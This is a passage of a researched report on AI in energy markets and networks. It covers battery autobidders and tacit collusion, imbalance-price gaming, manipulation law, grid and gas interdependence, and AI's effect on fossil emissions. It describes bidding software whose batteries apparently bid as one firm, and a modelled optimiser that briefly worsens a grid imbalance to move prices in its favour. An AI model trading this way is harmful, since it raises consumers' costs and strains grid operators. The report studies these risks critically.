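The estimates of λ were above 0.75, and mostly 1, where one provider ran roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced close to the market price. In those auctions, batteries with different owners bid as if they belonged to one company. The effect disappeared below 30%, and above 70% there were too few cases with several owners to tell whether it held. As a check, Eschenbaum assembled 500 groups of similar batteries that used other providers' software, and none explained the bids as well as the group that shared a provider.

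Hidden costs might instead explain the bids. An extra cost to the owner of $8 to $11 per megawatt-hour would account for the bids in two of the eight ranges of market share that Eschenbaum examined. Four ranges would require a higher cost, and in the remaining two no such cost would be enough. The study uses real bids but relies on a model to estimate the profit the owners gave up, and it does not show what the software's objective is or whether it learned to bid this way.

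The estimated cost to consumers is about 5.5 million Australian dollars a year, tiny in a market worth well over 10 billion. Eschenbaum expects the cost to grow as companies build more batteries. Fluence rejects the broader criticism of autobidders. It argues that faster equipment needs faster rebidding, that bidding systems differ fundamentally from the pricing algorithms used in other industries, and that existing law already prohibits collusion.

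### What Australian regulators concluded

The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, examined the risk in a staff paper, *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*. The paper considers the market vulnerable because electricity is the same whoever sells it, demand hardly responds to price, and competitors bid every five minutes and know a lot about each other. According to the paper, waiting for collusion to happen is unacceptable, detecting it may be prohibitively expensive, and banning the algorithms would give up their benefits. It recommends a working group with the competition and energy regulators. According to WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, a later market review by the Nelson Panel also called for these bodies to develop rules for rebidding and algorithmic bids.

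The staff paper also advises publishing only the information that bidders need to bid efficiently, and withholding data that reveal how much energy a competitor has stored. In July 2025 the market operator began publishing more data, including each region's total battery charge and, with a one-day delay, the charge of individual batteries. Eschenbaum found that bids then followed scarcity more closely, which helps batteries discharge when the grid needs them most. Batteries that shared a provider also behaved more alike. Withholding the data would probably weaken both effects.

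In August 2026, the Australian Energy Regulator's regular market review found no sign of sustained market power across the whole market. The regulator added that automation and battery bidding are making companies' conduct harder to assess, and that competition is weakest in the evening peak and overnight (AER, 2026). This is compatible with the small effect Eschenbaum found in the evening peak, the only part of the day tested. Energy-Storage.news' *'One market into many'* (2026) reports that evening and overnight prices were still well above their pre-2022 levels, but a shortage of flexible capacity could explain that without collusion. The AER plans to monitor changes in rebidding and to issue guidance.

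### Gaming the imbalance price

A single battery can move a price on its own if the settlement rules allow it. *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* (Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025) reports such a loophole in Belgium and the Netherlands. The reserves activated in each minute help determine the imbalance price, but a company pays or earns according to its total imbalance over the quarter-hour. A battery can therefore worsen the imbalance for one minute to move the price, and profit from that price during the other 14.

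Karimi Madahi and colleagues gave an optimiser a 10 MW battery and 2023 market data. In one Belgian quarter-hour the system had a small surplus, and the battery was due to charge at an average of 2.6 MW, which would help absorb it. The optimiser charged the battery in every minute except the seventh, when it discharged at full power. Belgium's grid operator was already using the most downward reserve in that minute, and the extra surplus forced it to activate more extreme bids. The price fell from −€85 to −€351 per megawatt-hour, and at a negative price the battery earns money by charging. The researchers put the gain at €693, but that is the figure for a full hour at 2.6 MW, and the gain for a quarter-hour is about €173.

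In another Belgian case, charging a battery steadily at 8.9 MW would have turned the surplus into a shortage and lost €305. The optimiser instead discharged the battery in the first minute, which triggered a slower reserve that stayed on until the end of the quarter-hour. The battery could then charge at the same average rate without reversing the imbalance, and it made €195.

Dutch prices are more exposed to this strategy than Belgian prices because the most extreme activated bid sets the Dutch price, whereas Belgium uses an average. In one Dutch case, the battery made the national imbalance worse in almost every minute and still received a favourable price, because the rules classed the period by the direction in which TenneT's activations were moving rather than by whether the country had a surplus or a shortage. In another, the battery stayed idle in minutes when the system was nearly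 balanced, which avoided two-price settlement and improved its result by €550.

These cases are modelled, and the optimiser did not learn. It also had perfect foresight of every minute, which no trader has. Nobody instructed it to worsen the imbalance, but its objective was revenue and did not account for harm to the system. *A review of imbalance price forecasting algorithms in Europe* (Verstraeten, Mascarenhas and Kazmi, 2026) describes a clear move towards machine learning in price forecasting but notes that published methods have made little use of minute-by-minute data. Better use of those data would help honest traders but also make gaming easier.

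Karimi Madahi and colleagues suggest settling every five minutes, so that a minute of harmful output would count three times as much in the company's total. Another option is to count the minutes in which a company helped.

### Manipulation rules and intent

European energy law defines manipulation largely by its effect. Under REMIT, the EU regulation on wholesale energy markets, an order can be manipulative if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, even if no one intended it. The same applies to an order that holds a price at an artificial level, unless the company shows legitimate reasons and follows accepted market practice. Intent is part of the definition only for attempted manipulation. Since 2024 the regulation has also required companies that trade by algorithm to test and monitor their systems, notify regulators and keep records. A battery that discharges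 into a surplus for one minute to move the price might well fall under these rules.

The US rule is closer to a law against fraud. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must show that a company used a deceptive scheme or statement and acted knowingly or recklessly. If a learning program learns a harmful strategy by itself, the company may have a defence at first. That defence weakens if staff noticed the pattern and left the program running, or if nobody checked what it was doing.

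Tacit collusion is harder to challenge under competition law in both the US and Europe. The law prohibits agreements and, in Europe, concerted practices, but not high prices as such, so programs that independently learn to bid high may not break it in either place. An allegation is easier to bring when companies share a software provider. A legal guide from Mondaq (2026) warns US generators that using similar AI models could expose them to claims of tacit collusion or manipulation, even if the coordination was unintentional. It recommends audit trails and human oversight as a defence.

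According to the AEMC, Australian rules prohibit false or misleading bids but allow a generator to rebid based on what it believes, even if the belief is unreasonable. The test was written for human traders, and it is unclear how it applies to a neural network's forecast.

### RAND's model of spreading adoption

Software can also make a shared system worse through its mistakes. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper, modelled a grid as a game. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, companies that manage many customers' demand, choose how much to consume. Each operator's payoff is roughly

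own benefit or minus own cost − K × |demand − supply|

where K is large, so everyone suffers from a mismatch. At each step the model selects one operator at random, which may change its amount unless it has lost its connection. It chooses action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp[T u(a)] / Σ exp[T u(b)]

where u is the payoff and the sum runs over all the actions b open to it. A high T means that the operator nearly always picks the best action. With a lower T, it sometimes picks a poor one.

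The researchers gave some operators advantages that AI might provide, testing them one at a time. They tried one, three, six, ten and twelve adopters among the generators, with the same number among the aggregators, and did 50 runs of 1,000 steps at each level. They also tested adoption in only one of the two groups.

| Ability of adopters | How the model represents it | Result as adoption spread |
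|---|---|---|
| Wider choice of actions | Any permitted amount, while others can only choose amounts near their present one | More runs dropped to a much lower total payoff |
| Faster decisions | More frequent turns | Runs settled at a stable level |
| More reliable communications | Half the chance of losing the connection | Runs settled at a stable level |
| Better selection | A higher T | Runs settled at a stable level |

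Only the wider choice of actions led to worse outcomes. With few adopters, the total payoff climbed close to its highest level and stayed there. With more adopters, it climbed faster, but more runs later fell to the lower level. The best number of adopters is six of each type in the paper's text but three in its chart.

The falls began with rare mistakes. Suppose an ordinary operator can change its output by 10 MW in one turn and an adopter by 200 MW. An ordinary operator's mistake creates a mismatch of at most 10 MW, which the next operator can usually offset. An adopter's mistake can create a 200 MW mismatch, which would take ordinary operators 20 correct turns to remove, and the next operator may already be at its limit or may also make a mistake. In the model, ordinary operators acted as a buffer because none of them could do much damage, and each adopter reduced that buffer.

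When the researchers also restricted adopters to nearby actions, the runs stabilised at a level worse than the best result with a few unrestricted adopters, but the shortfall was only about a fifth of that in the failed runs. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or using AI only in positions where a bad decision would have limited consequences.

The result is based on one algorithm, and none of the operators in it learns. The adopters follow the original published method, in which every operator could choose freely. The researchers restricted the other operators' choices to represent people. Their replication of the original model was also incomplete. It produced the same falls from a high total to a lower one, which the original paper had not reported, and the researchers had no access to the original code to find out why. The instability may therefore come partly from their version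 of the model. The game also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, which could make a large mistake much worse.

The test varied one ability at a time, so the adopters with a wider choice of actions made poor selections under the same rule as everyone else. But a company buying such software would also expect it to make fewer mistakes. If it did, a wide choice might be safe at much higher levels of adoption, though any remaining mistake would be just as large.

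## Gas and electricity networks that depend on each other

The operators in RAND's game shared one grid, so each paid for a mismatch. Gas pipelines and power grids are separate networks with separate operators. A saving in one network can cause a shortage in the other, and that shortage won't appear in the accounts of the company that made the saving.

Gas-fired power stations need gas above a minimum pressure, and much of the equipment that produces and moves the gas needs electricity. Gas-fired plants made up 52% of generating capacity on the main Texas grid in early 2021. Compressors have increasingly run on electricity instead of gas, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator and the body that writes reliability standards for North American grids.

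### How one network passes risk to the other

Suppose a grid is 100 MW short, and the operator cuts off customers who use 100 MW. Among them is a gas processing plant that uses 10 MW and supplies the fuel for 300 MW of generation. The cut balances the grid at first, because the pipes still hold some gas. A few hours later the power stations run out of fuel, and the grid is 300 MW short. Software that chooses the cheapest demand to cut will choose the processing plant if its owner asks a low price, because the software's objective includes the payment but not the lost gas.

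A pipeline optimiser can make the same kind of mistake in the other direction. *A Bilevel Market Equilibrium Model for Natural Gas Pipeline Network Operations* (2026) describes how the market usually settles how much gas each customer will receive before the pipeline operator finds the cheapest compressor settings that deliver those amounts. The calculation leaves out a power station that has ordered no gas for the evening, even if a drop in wind is likely to force it to start.

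Contracts add to the problem because companies build pipelines mainly for customers who pay for guaranteed capacity, while many power stations buy cheaper gas or transport that the seller can interrupt. That saving is reasonable on most days, but in severe cold, homes need more gas for heating just as the grid needs more electricity from power stations.

### The Texas winter storm of February 2021

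At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February 2021, as power stations across Texas were failing in extreme cold, the grid operator ERCOT ordered the first 1,000 MW of power cuts. The grid's frequency kept falling, and at one point operators had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the whole grid. The cuts reached 20,000 MW that evening. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, and at least 210 died, mostly from causes connected with the outages.

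Gas production in Texas fell to 70% below its January average, and some of the power cuts hit the gas industry. Local network companies kept lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, whose supply they would protect. Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on these lists. One reason may have been the application form, which excluded "field services", a category that normally includes gas producers. ERCOT set the total size of the cuts but did not choose which circuits to disconnect, and it had not anticipated that the cuts would reduce the gas supply.

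At least one producer had also registered sites in an ERCOT demand response programme, which pays customers to let the operator cut their power in an emergency. The producer described these sites as having high electricity use and low output. The inquiry had data from only a sample of producers and concluded that others could have done the same.

The power cuts made the gas shortage worse but did not start it. Freezing and other weather problems caused 58% of the fall in gas production across Texas and neighbouring states. Loss of power caused 21.5% or 23.5% (the report gives both figures). Nobody knows how much of that came from deliberate cuts and how much from storm damage to power lines. Loss of power accounted for 18% of the production lost in the 24 hours from 9 a.m. on 14 February, and about two-thirds of that period had passed before the first cut. By the time of the first cut, 60%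 of the gas-fired units that ran into fuel problems had already done so. Most pipelines had backup power at their major sites, so the cuts affected few of them.

The links between the two networks failed because of contracts, an application form and switching plans drawn up in advance, not because of AI. An optimiser working from the same lists would have cut off the same gas sites, only faster. The risk was already known. After a cold spell in 2011, investigators named power cuts, frozen wells and icy roads as the three main causes of lost gas production.

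### Protecting gas sites from power cuts

Texas changed its rules within the year. ERCOT's *Prohibit Participation of Critical Loads as Load Resources or ERS Resources* (2021), which the state's utility regulator approved that October, keeps critical sites out of the paid programmes. The trade group TAEBA had objected to the exclusion in its *NPRR Comments* (2021), arguing that the payments encourage customers to install backup generators. It preferred that ERCOT see each customer's plan for cutting demand, so that a site could take part without risking its critical equipment.

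A state law, Senate Bill 3, ordered officials to map the electricity supply chain, including the gas sites that power stations depend on. On 30 November 2021, the state's electricity and gas regulators adopted rules for designating critical gas sites, according to a notice from ERCOT (2021). Under the law, only sites that have prepared for severe weather can be designated as critical, which makes sense because a frozen well produces no gas even if its power supply is protected.

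A federal standard now provides similar protections. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024) explains that transmission companies must identify and prioritise critical gas sites in their plans. Texas RE's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance* adds that grid operators may not count on these sites to reduce demand during extreme cold, and that local distribution companies must now comply.

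Each gas site protected from power cuts leaves fewer circuits to share the next one. During the storm, network companies had already set aside so many circuits for critical customers and automatic emergency cuts that some could not rotate the outages, and the same homes had no power for days. The protected list should therefore separate the sites that keep power stations running from those that only produce gas.

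### Compressor schedules and stored gas

Pipeline operators face a quieter version of the same conflict every day, when they decide how much pressure to maintain. Adebiyi, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Control of Dynamic Gas Networks Using Gaussian Processes with Chance-Constraint Reformulation*, write the power that a compressor needs as

W = η f (α^((γ−1)/γ) − 1)

where f is the mass of gas flowing per second, α is the outlet pressure divided by the inlet pressure, and η and γ are constants that depend on the gas and its temperature. The optimiser minimises the total for all compressors while keeping the pressure everywhere between a lower and an upper limit. Friction uses up pressure along each pipe according to

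p₁² − p₂² = κf²

where p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the two ends and κ is the pipe's resistance.

This example uses the pipe from the first section, which is 100 km long and 1 m across. It assumes that the pipe carries 200 kg of gas a second and that κf² is 900 bar². Gas reaches the compressor at 45 bar, and customers at the far end need at least 40 bar. With η = 0.6 MJ/kg and γ = 1.3, two possible schedules compare as follows.

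| | Higher pressure | Lower pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure at the far end | 50 bar | 42 bar |
| Pressure after the compressor | 58.3 bar | 51.6 bar |
| Compressor power | 7.4 MW | 3.9 MW |
| Stored gas available above the 40 bar limit | 7.5 GWh | 1.5 GWh |
| Time it could supply an extra 400 MW power station | About 10 hours | About 2 hours |

The lower pressure nearly halves the compressor's energy use, saving about €5,000 a day at €60 per megawatt-hour, but it uses up four-fifths of the available stored gas. Both schedules meet every order and stay within every limit. The times assume that no extra gas enters the pipe and that the power station turns 55% of the gas's energy into electricity. They ignore the steeper pressure drop from the extra flow, so the real times would be shorter. If two such stations started together, the low-pressure pipe could supply them for less than an hour.

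On a long pipeline with several compressor stations, running at high pressure can use less energy overall than running at low pressure, because denser gas loses less pressure to friction. The saving from low pressure is clearest on the last stretch, where the gas does not need compressing again.

This kind of scheduling doesn't require machine learning. In *Efficient Dynamic Compressor Optimization in Natural Gas Transmission Systems*, Mak, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2015) used conventional optimisation on networks with more than 6,000 km of pipe. They studied the problem because gas-fired plants backing up wind and solar power were making gas flows larger and more variable. A learned model can also replace the full equations, as it can for power flow.

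### A learned model of the pressure margin

Adebiyi and colleagues, at the University of Houston and Los Alamos National Laboratory, tested this on a simulated network with eight nodes and three compressors. Their model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction together with an estimate of its uncertainty. It predicted the smallest pressure margin anywhere in the network. The optimiser could accept a schedule only if

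μ − zσ ≥ 0

where μ is the predicted margin on a transformed scale, σ its estimated uncertainty, and z is 2.33 for a 1% risk of low pressure, as it was for a 1% risk of overloading the power line.

The model explained 99% of the variation in the margin on 4,490 test cases that it had not seen. The researchers then had the optimiser choose schedules for 500 days with steady flows and checked each schedule against the full physics. In these checks, the pressure fell below the minimum on 71% of the days.

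On the random test cases, the model's errors averaged almost zero. On the chosen schedules, the errors were hardly more scattered, but nearly all were overestimates of the margin, and the average error was 2.7 times the model's own uncertainty estimate. The cheapest schedules that seem safe tend to be those whose safety the model overestimates, just as the cooling controller's search favoured settings whose energy use its networks underestimated.

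Adebiyi and colleagues corrected the problem by feeding the results of the physics checks back into the model. After four rounds, each covering 32 new days, the schedules chosen at the 1% setting caused no violations on the 500 test days. These schedules needed only 0.7% more compressor work than the true optimum, so the unsafe schedules had saved very little. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of data, the violation rate was 0.2% when the researchers added the data without changing the model's fitted settings, but 20.2% when they refitted everything.

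Schedules that changed every hour made violations harder to prevent. At the 1% setting, the violation rate began at 15% and fell to 2.3% after twelve rounds. The researchers then widened the safety allowance to match the errors they had observed. On 1,000 new days, the violation rate was 1.03%, and compressor work rose by less than 1%.

But the 1% covers only errors in the model. Adebiyi and colleagues gave the optimiser each day's gas demand in advance, so it did not have to allow for a power station starting without notice. Even a perfectly calibrated version could choose the low-pressure schedule in the table. These results are all simulated.

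### Optimising both networks together

A joint optimiser would count the power station's losses as well as the compressor's energy. In the example, it would choose the pressure p to minimise

C(p) + q × R(p)

where C is the daily cost of compression, q is the chance that the grid will call on the power station that day, and R is the cost to the grid if the gas runs out. Suppose the grid needs the station for ten hours. With the lower pressure it stops after two, and the grid has to replace 400 MW for eight hours. If replacement power costs €30 more per megawatt-hour, R is €96,000, and the higher pressure is worth its cost if such calls come more often than about once every 19 days.

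If no other generation replaces the lost output, customers lose 3,200 MWh. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, whom FERC and NERC cite, put the average loss to businesses at $6,733 per megawatt-hour. That makes the loss about $21.5 million, more than ten years of the compressor savings. The cost of optimising the two networks separately therefore depends mostly on how much spare generation the grid has. It may be close to zero in a mild spring and very high in a week like that of the Texas storm.

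Calculating the joint optimum is easier than getting two companies to follow it. The pipeline operator pays for the extra compression, while the power station and its customers benefit. Unless somebody pays for the stored gas, the operator has no financial reason to keep it. Joint models can also help regulators. *Simulating Arbitrage Optimization for Market Monitoring in Gas and Electricity Transmission Networks* (2026) uses one to study trading across both markets.

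Some interactions between gas and electricity networks happen too quickly for daily schedules to manage. *Coordinated Dynamic Operation of Integrated Electrolyzer-Compressor Systems* (2026) simulates an electric compressor fed by an electrolyser, which makes hydrogen from water. When the compressor's motor was disturbed and the electrolyser kept producing at the same rate, pressure and flow fluctuated and the compressor came close to its maximum flow. Adjusting the hydrogen flow in response to the motor removed the fluctuations. The simulation's numbers do not apply to natural gas, but it shows why two controllers may need a direct signal between them.

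### Earlier warning

Better forecasts could partly replace a permanent margin. In the example, raising the pipe from the lower pressure to the higher one takes about 6 GWh of gas, which would take 12 hours to add if 5% more gas entered than left. A pipeline operator who learned by early morning that the wind would drop that evening could save money on ordinary days and fill the pipe when the grid was likely to need the gas. AI may be well suited to this forecasting, since the same weather forecast can feed predictions of wind output, heating demand and the gas that power stations will burn.

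Evidence from Texas partly supports this argument. Pipeline companies stored extra gas in their pipes before the storm, which delayed the effect of falling production on some power stations. Demand forecasts could also have been much better. ERCOT's seasonal forecast for an extreme winter peak was 14.3% below actual demand, partly because the historical data contained few severe cold spells. A machine-learning model trained on the same winters would also have had few severe cold spells to learn from.

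Whether companies can share the forecasts depends partly on the law. Since 2013 FERC has expressly allowed interstate pipelines and power companies to exchange confidential operating information, but neither may pass it on to third parties or to its own marketing staff. Gas production is almost entirely outside federal regulation. The 2021 inquiry suggested that officials and companies discuss pooling gas data by region, possibly through a voluntary coordinator.

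A warning is also useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. ERCOT issued its first cold-weather notice on 8 February, a week before the worst of the storm. On its grid, 41 units could switch to a second fuel, such as oil, if their main supply failed. Operators tried to switch 14 of them, and 12 of those either failed to switch or later had outages linked to the second fuel. One of the causes was that units had never run on that fuel before.

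## Cheaper production, higher output and emissions

A pipeline operator's saving can become a power station's loss. A saving can also shrink with no fault in any network, because people use more of whatever has become cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect and measure it as

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

Suppose engineers expect a new controller to save a family 2,000 kWh of heating a year. Because its bills are smaller, the family keeps the living room a degree warmer and saves only 1,500 kWh, so the rebound is 25%. A rebound above 100% means energy use has gone up.

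Direct rebound occurs when people use more of a service because it has become cheaper, as when a family keeps its living room warmer. If the family spends the money it saved on a flight, the fuel for that flight is an indirect rebound. Economy-wide rebound also includes the effects of changes in prices and growth. When a million homes burn less gas, for example, its price falls and a fertiliser factory may buy more. Growth could matter even more. MIT Sloan reports a run of the climate simulator En-ROADS in which AI raises world output by 25% and expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. The 25% is an assumption, and nobody has observed growth of that kind from AI.

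### Heating, cooling and electricity

For small improvements, the direct rebound depends on how strongly people respond to cost. Let S be the warmth a family uses and η the warmth it gets from each unit of energy. If a 1% fall in the cost of warmth raises its use by ε%, energy use E = S/η varies as

E ∝ η^(ε − 1)

A 1% gain in efficiency then cuts energy use by about (1 − ε)%, so the rebound is ε. A family with an ε of 0.2 loses a fifth of the expected saving.

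Economists disagree more about the economy-wide total than about the direct effect. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues argued in 2013 that changes in behaviour reduce the intended energy savings by 5% to 30%, and that this loss, known as rebound, stays below about 60% once wider economic effects are included. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies in 2021 and concluded that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings. The two estimates overlap, but the difference matters for policy because efficiency cuts energy use fairly dependably when rebound is 20% and probably needs a tax or a cap beside it when rebound is 60% or more. Both estimates rely on models because nobody can observe how much energy the world would have used without the efficiency improvements.

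Field results are also hard to interpret because the expected saving is an estimate. Meredith Fowlie and colleagues studied home insulation in Michigan and found that it saved less than half the energy engineers had projected. The formula would give a rebound above 50%. But they found no significant rise in indoor temperatures, so the projections were probably too optimistic. A Mexican programme that replaced old appliances is a clearer case of rebound. Lucas Davis and colleagues found that new refrigerators saved about a quarter of the predicted electricity, while households with new air conditioners used more electricity than before.

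Neither programme involved learning software. The field trials of learned building controllers lasted from one to about three months, which may be too short for people to change their habits. Office workers who never see the energy bill have little reason to turn up the cooling when it gets cheaper, so in a commercial building most of the rebound is likely to be indirect.

Rebound may also shrink the 13.5 exajoules a year that the IEA thinks existing AI applications could save by 2035. If that figure excludes rebound, a 30% rebound would leave 9.5 exajoules and a 60% rebound 5.4. In the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh put the potential savings in industry alone at 8 exajoules. To achieve such savings, companies would first have to overcome a shortage of digital skills, poor data and, for many regulated utilities, rules that reward spending on equipment over spending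 on software.

### Finding, drilling and lifting oil

Oil companies look for new fields with seismic surveys, which send sound into the ground and record the echoes. Machine-learning models help geologists pick out the rock structures that might hold oil, and the main financial benefit is fewer dry wells. Suppose an exploration well costs $60 million. If one in four finds oil, each discovery costs an average of $240 million. If better interpretation raises the success rate to one in three, the average falls to $180 million.

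During drilling, software can help place wells and keep the drill bit inside a thin layer of oil-bearing rock. Once a field is producing, better settings, fewer breakdowns and a smaller offshore crew lower its running costs, though extra wear on the pumps can offset some of the savings.

Most published results are companies' own claims. The Abu Dhabi state company ADNOC said an AI agent improved the accuracy of its seismic processing by 70% in a 90-day trial, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency also credits Chevron's combination of physics and machine learning with cutting the time to build a geological model from months to hours. InfoCom's *Η AI μπορεί να αυξήσει τις εκπομπές ενισχύοντας την παραγωγή ορυκτών καυσίμων* (2026) reports that the Norwegian company Equinor attributed 27 discoveries to AI and new seismic technology, and that Saudi Aramco said AI had raised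 its productivity. These claims are good evidence that operators use learning systems but weak evidence of extra oil, because they don't show what the same companies would have found with their old methods.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could cut the cost of drilling new wells in the United States by about 30% and add 10 to 30 billion barrels to recoverable reserves, according to the engineering institution IET. Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie thinks existing fields worldwide could yield an extra 470 billion barrels, but Beer's *A trillion more barrels of oil* (2025) gives the consultancy's figure as a trillion. Beer adds that burning the trillion barrels would release more than 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Yet Wood Mackenzie also expects the world to use only about a trillion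 barrels through 2050, so most of the newly recoverable oil would have to replace oil from elsewhere or stay in the ground.

The IEA itself gives a more cautious estimate, that widespread use of AI could lower the cost of finding, developing and operating a new deepwater project by up to 10%, or roughly $2.50 a barrel. Such a project now costs about $10 a barrel to develop and $15 a barrel to operate. The agency thinks costs are unlikely to fall across all production, because many older facilities lack the equipment that AI needs. InfoCom also attributes to the IEA an estimate that AI could increase technically recoverable oil and gas by 5%. That figure may come from an older IEA report on digital technology in general. According to UGcenter, the older report gave the same 5% increase, along with a 10% to 20% reduction in production costs. Part of those gains would come from better sensors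 and ordinary computing rather than AI.

### From lower costs to higher output

Let εs be the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises 1% relative to their costs, and εd the percentage by which buyers reduce their use when the price rises 1%. If every producer's unit cost falls by a share k, the price moves until supply and demand change by the same amount:

change in output = εs × (k + change in price) = −εd × change in price

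Solving for output gives

change in output = k × εs·εd / (εs + εd)

With a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 0.3, a 10% fall in cost raises output by about 1.9% and lowers the price by about 6%. These elasticities are illustrative values for the response over several years. Both are smaller in the first year, because producers have had little time to drill and drivers still own the same cars. If both were a fifth as large, output would rise by only 0.4%.

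The calculation changes when only some producers use the software. If they account for a tenth of world production, their own output rises by 4.7% but the world's by only 0.19%, because the lower price makes everyone else produce less. For a very small producer, the share of each extra barrel that replaces somebody else's oil is

εs / (εs + εd)

or 62.5% with the same elasticities. The remaining 37.5% is additional consumption.

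The formula leaves out production quotas. An OPEC+ member that already produces its full quota makes more profit when its costs fall, but does not gain the right to sell more. Fuel taxes also weaken the link, because a 6% fall in the oil price lowers the pump price by less than 6%.

It also leaves out how long fields stay open. Suppose a field's output declines by 10% a year, its running costs are fixed, and the owner will close it when revenue no longer covers them. If software cuts those costs by 10%, closure comes later by

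ln(1/0.9) / 0.1 ≈ 1 year

The field's total output grows by about a year's production at the daily rate at which it would previously have closed, even though it may never produce more per day than before. A comparison of daily output would not show this increase.

### The argument about enabled emissions

Campaigners use the term "enabled emissions" for the carbon dioxide from oil, gas and coal that companies would not have produced without AI. Holly Alpine resigned from Microsoft in 2024 partly over its contracts with oil companies. In her resignation email, published by Drilled, she wrote that this work was "negating all of our good work" on the environment. She and Will Alpine, another former Microsoft employee, now run the Enabled Emissions Campaign.

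A podcast description on Brapodd links Microsoft's Exxon deal to 50,000 barrels of oil a day and its Chevron deal to 400,000. It converts these to 6.4 million and 51 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 17 million tonnes for Microsoft's own footprint in its 2023 financial year. These figures assume that the software was responsible for all the barrels and that none of them replaced other producers' output. If the first assumption holds but 62.5% of the oil replaced other output, the two deals together would add about 22 million tonnes instead of 57 million, which is still more than Microsoft's footprint.

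The Alpines, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev of Purdue University modelled AI's effects on the world economy in a study that *npj Climate Action* published in August 2026. In their model, AI makes both renewable and fossil energy more productive, and prices, output and consumption then adjust. According to Fakti's *Artificial intelligence could increase carbon emissions, not reduce them*, annual emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes when both industries adopted AI in parallel, equal to 1.2% to 4.8% of energy-related emissions in 2024. AI in fossil energy alone added 0.6 to 2.4 billion tonnes, mainly through cheaper extraction and less through more efficient coal and gas power stations. Renewables needed a productivity gain of 4% to 5% to cancel the emissions from each 1% gain in fossil fuels.

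Whether emissions rise or fall depends heavily on the assumption that fossil fuel and renewable producers adopt AI in parallel. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports that, across the 64 scenarios, emissions fell only when AI brought no productivity gain to fossil fuels. Holly Alpine calls the assumption of parallel adoption conservative, since oil companies already use AI at scale and many renewable applications are still pilots. However, the model leaves out breakthroughs that AI might speed up, such as fusion or long-duration storage, and it is static, so it can't represent an energy system that becomes cleaner over time. A carbon price of $80 a tonne reduced the net increase in emissions to 0.7 billion tonnes, and a price of $308 reduced it to about 0.1 billion.

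As a rough check, the supply and demand formula implies that a 10% fall in production costs for all fossil fuels would raise emissions by about 1.9%, or 0.7 billion tonnes. This is close to the bottom of the study's range for fossil fuels alone. To reach the top of the range, costs would have to fall by about 34%, or producers and buyers would have to respond much more strongly. The higher estimates therefore need more evidence than the general claim that cheaper extraction adds emissions.

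The Grantham Research Institute and the consultancy Systemiq estimate that using AI in power, transport and food could avoid 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035, according to LSE. Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* attributes a lower figure, 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, to the IEA. Lynn Kaack of the Hertie School, who commented on a draft of the Alpine study, told InfoCom that many earlier studies weighed such savings against data centres' energy use but not against higher oil and gas production. Subtracting the largest estimate of added fossil emissions from the lowest Grantham figure leaves a saving of 0.8 billion tonnes, while subtracting it from the IEA's figure leaves an increase of 1 billion. Neither result is a forecast, because the studies cover different gases, sectors and dates, but whether AI raises or lowers emissions overall can depend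 on which estimates are used.

### The industry's replies

The American Petroleum Institute, the US industry's main trade group, told Axios that companies are producing more energy while reducing emissions. Lower emissions per barrel can offset higher output, but only up to a point. Suppose burning a barrel releases 400 kg of carbon dioxide, and producing and transporting it releases another 80 kg. Software that cuts the 80 kg by a tenth saves 8 tonnes on every 1,000 barrels. Each extra barrel then adds 472 kg but displaces 300 kg from other producers, a net increase of 172 kg, so a rise in output of about 4.7% cancels the saving. If the same software also lowered a small producer's costs by 10%, output would rise by about 5%, and the added emissions would roughly equal the saving.

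Methane is the industry's best argument because some of the benefit is already observable. The UN Environment Programme uses AI to find large leaks in satellite images and alerts governments and companies. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) compares the resulting benefit in oil and gas to the annual emissions of almost 24 million petrol cars, or very roughly 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI is responsible for only part of this benefit, which also depended on satellites to detect the leaks and people to repair them.

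The IEA estimates that continuous leak detection at sites now inspected quarterly or less often could avoid nearly 2 million tonnes of methane a year, equivalent to about 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. It would also cost about $1.60 per million British thermal units of gas, compared with $2.30 for quarterly inspections. If a 10% cost cut across all oil production raised world oil use by 1.9%, from about 100 million barrels a day, burning the extra oil would release some 270 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The methane saving would offset the emissions from the extra oil only if the cost cut reached no more than about a fifth of world production. Measured over 20 years instead of the usual 100, methane's warming effect relative to carbon dioxide is nearly three times as large, which raises that limit to about three-fifths. But a company can install leak detection without using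 AI to drill more wells, so the methane saving does not justify the extra drilling.

Oil producers also argue that their output replaces oil that somebody else would have sold. The elasticities imply that this is true for well over half of each barrel. To cancel the emissions completely at that rate, the displaced oil would have to cause emissions of 768 kg a barrel instead of 480 kg, so its production and transport emissions would have to be more than four times the assumed level. Replacement could be complete if OPEC+ cut its quotas to defend the price, since total supply would then stay the same. But quotas change for many reasons, and a software supplier cannot count on such a cut.

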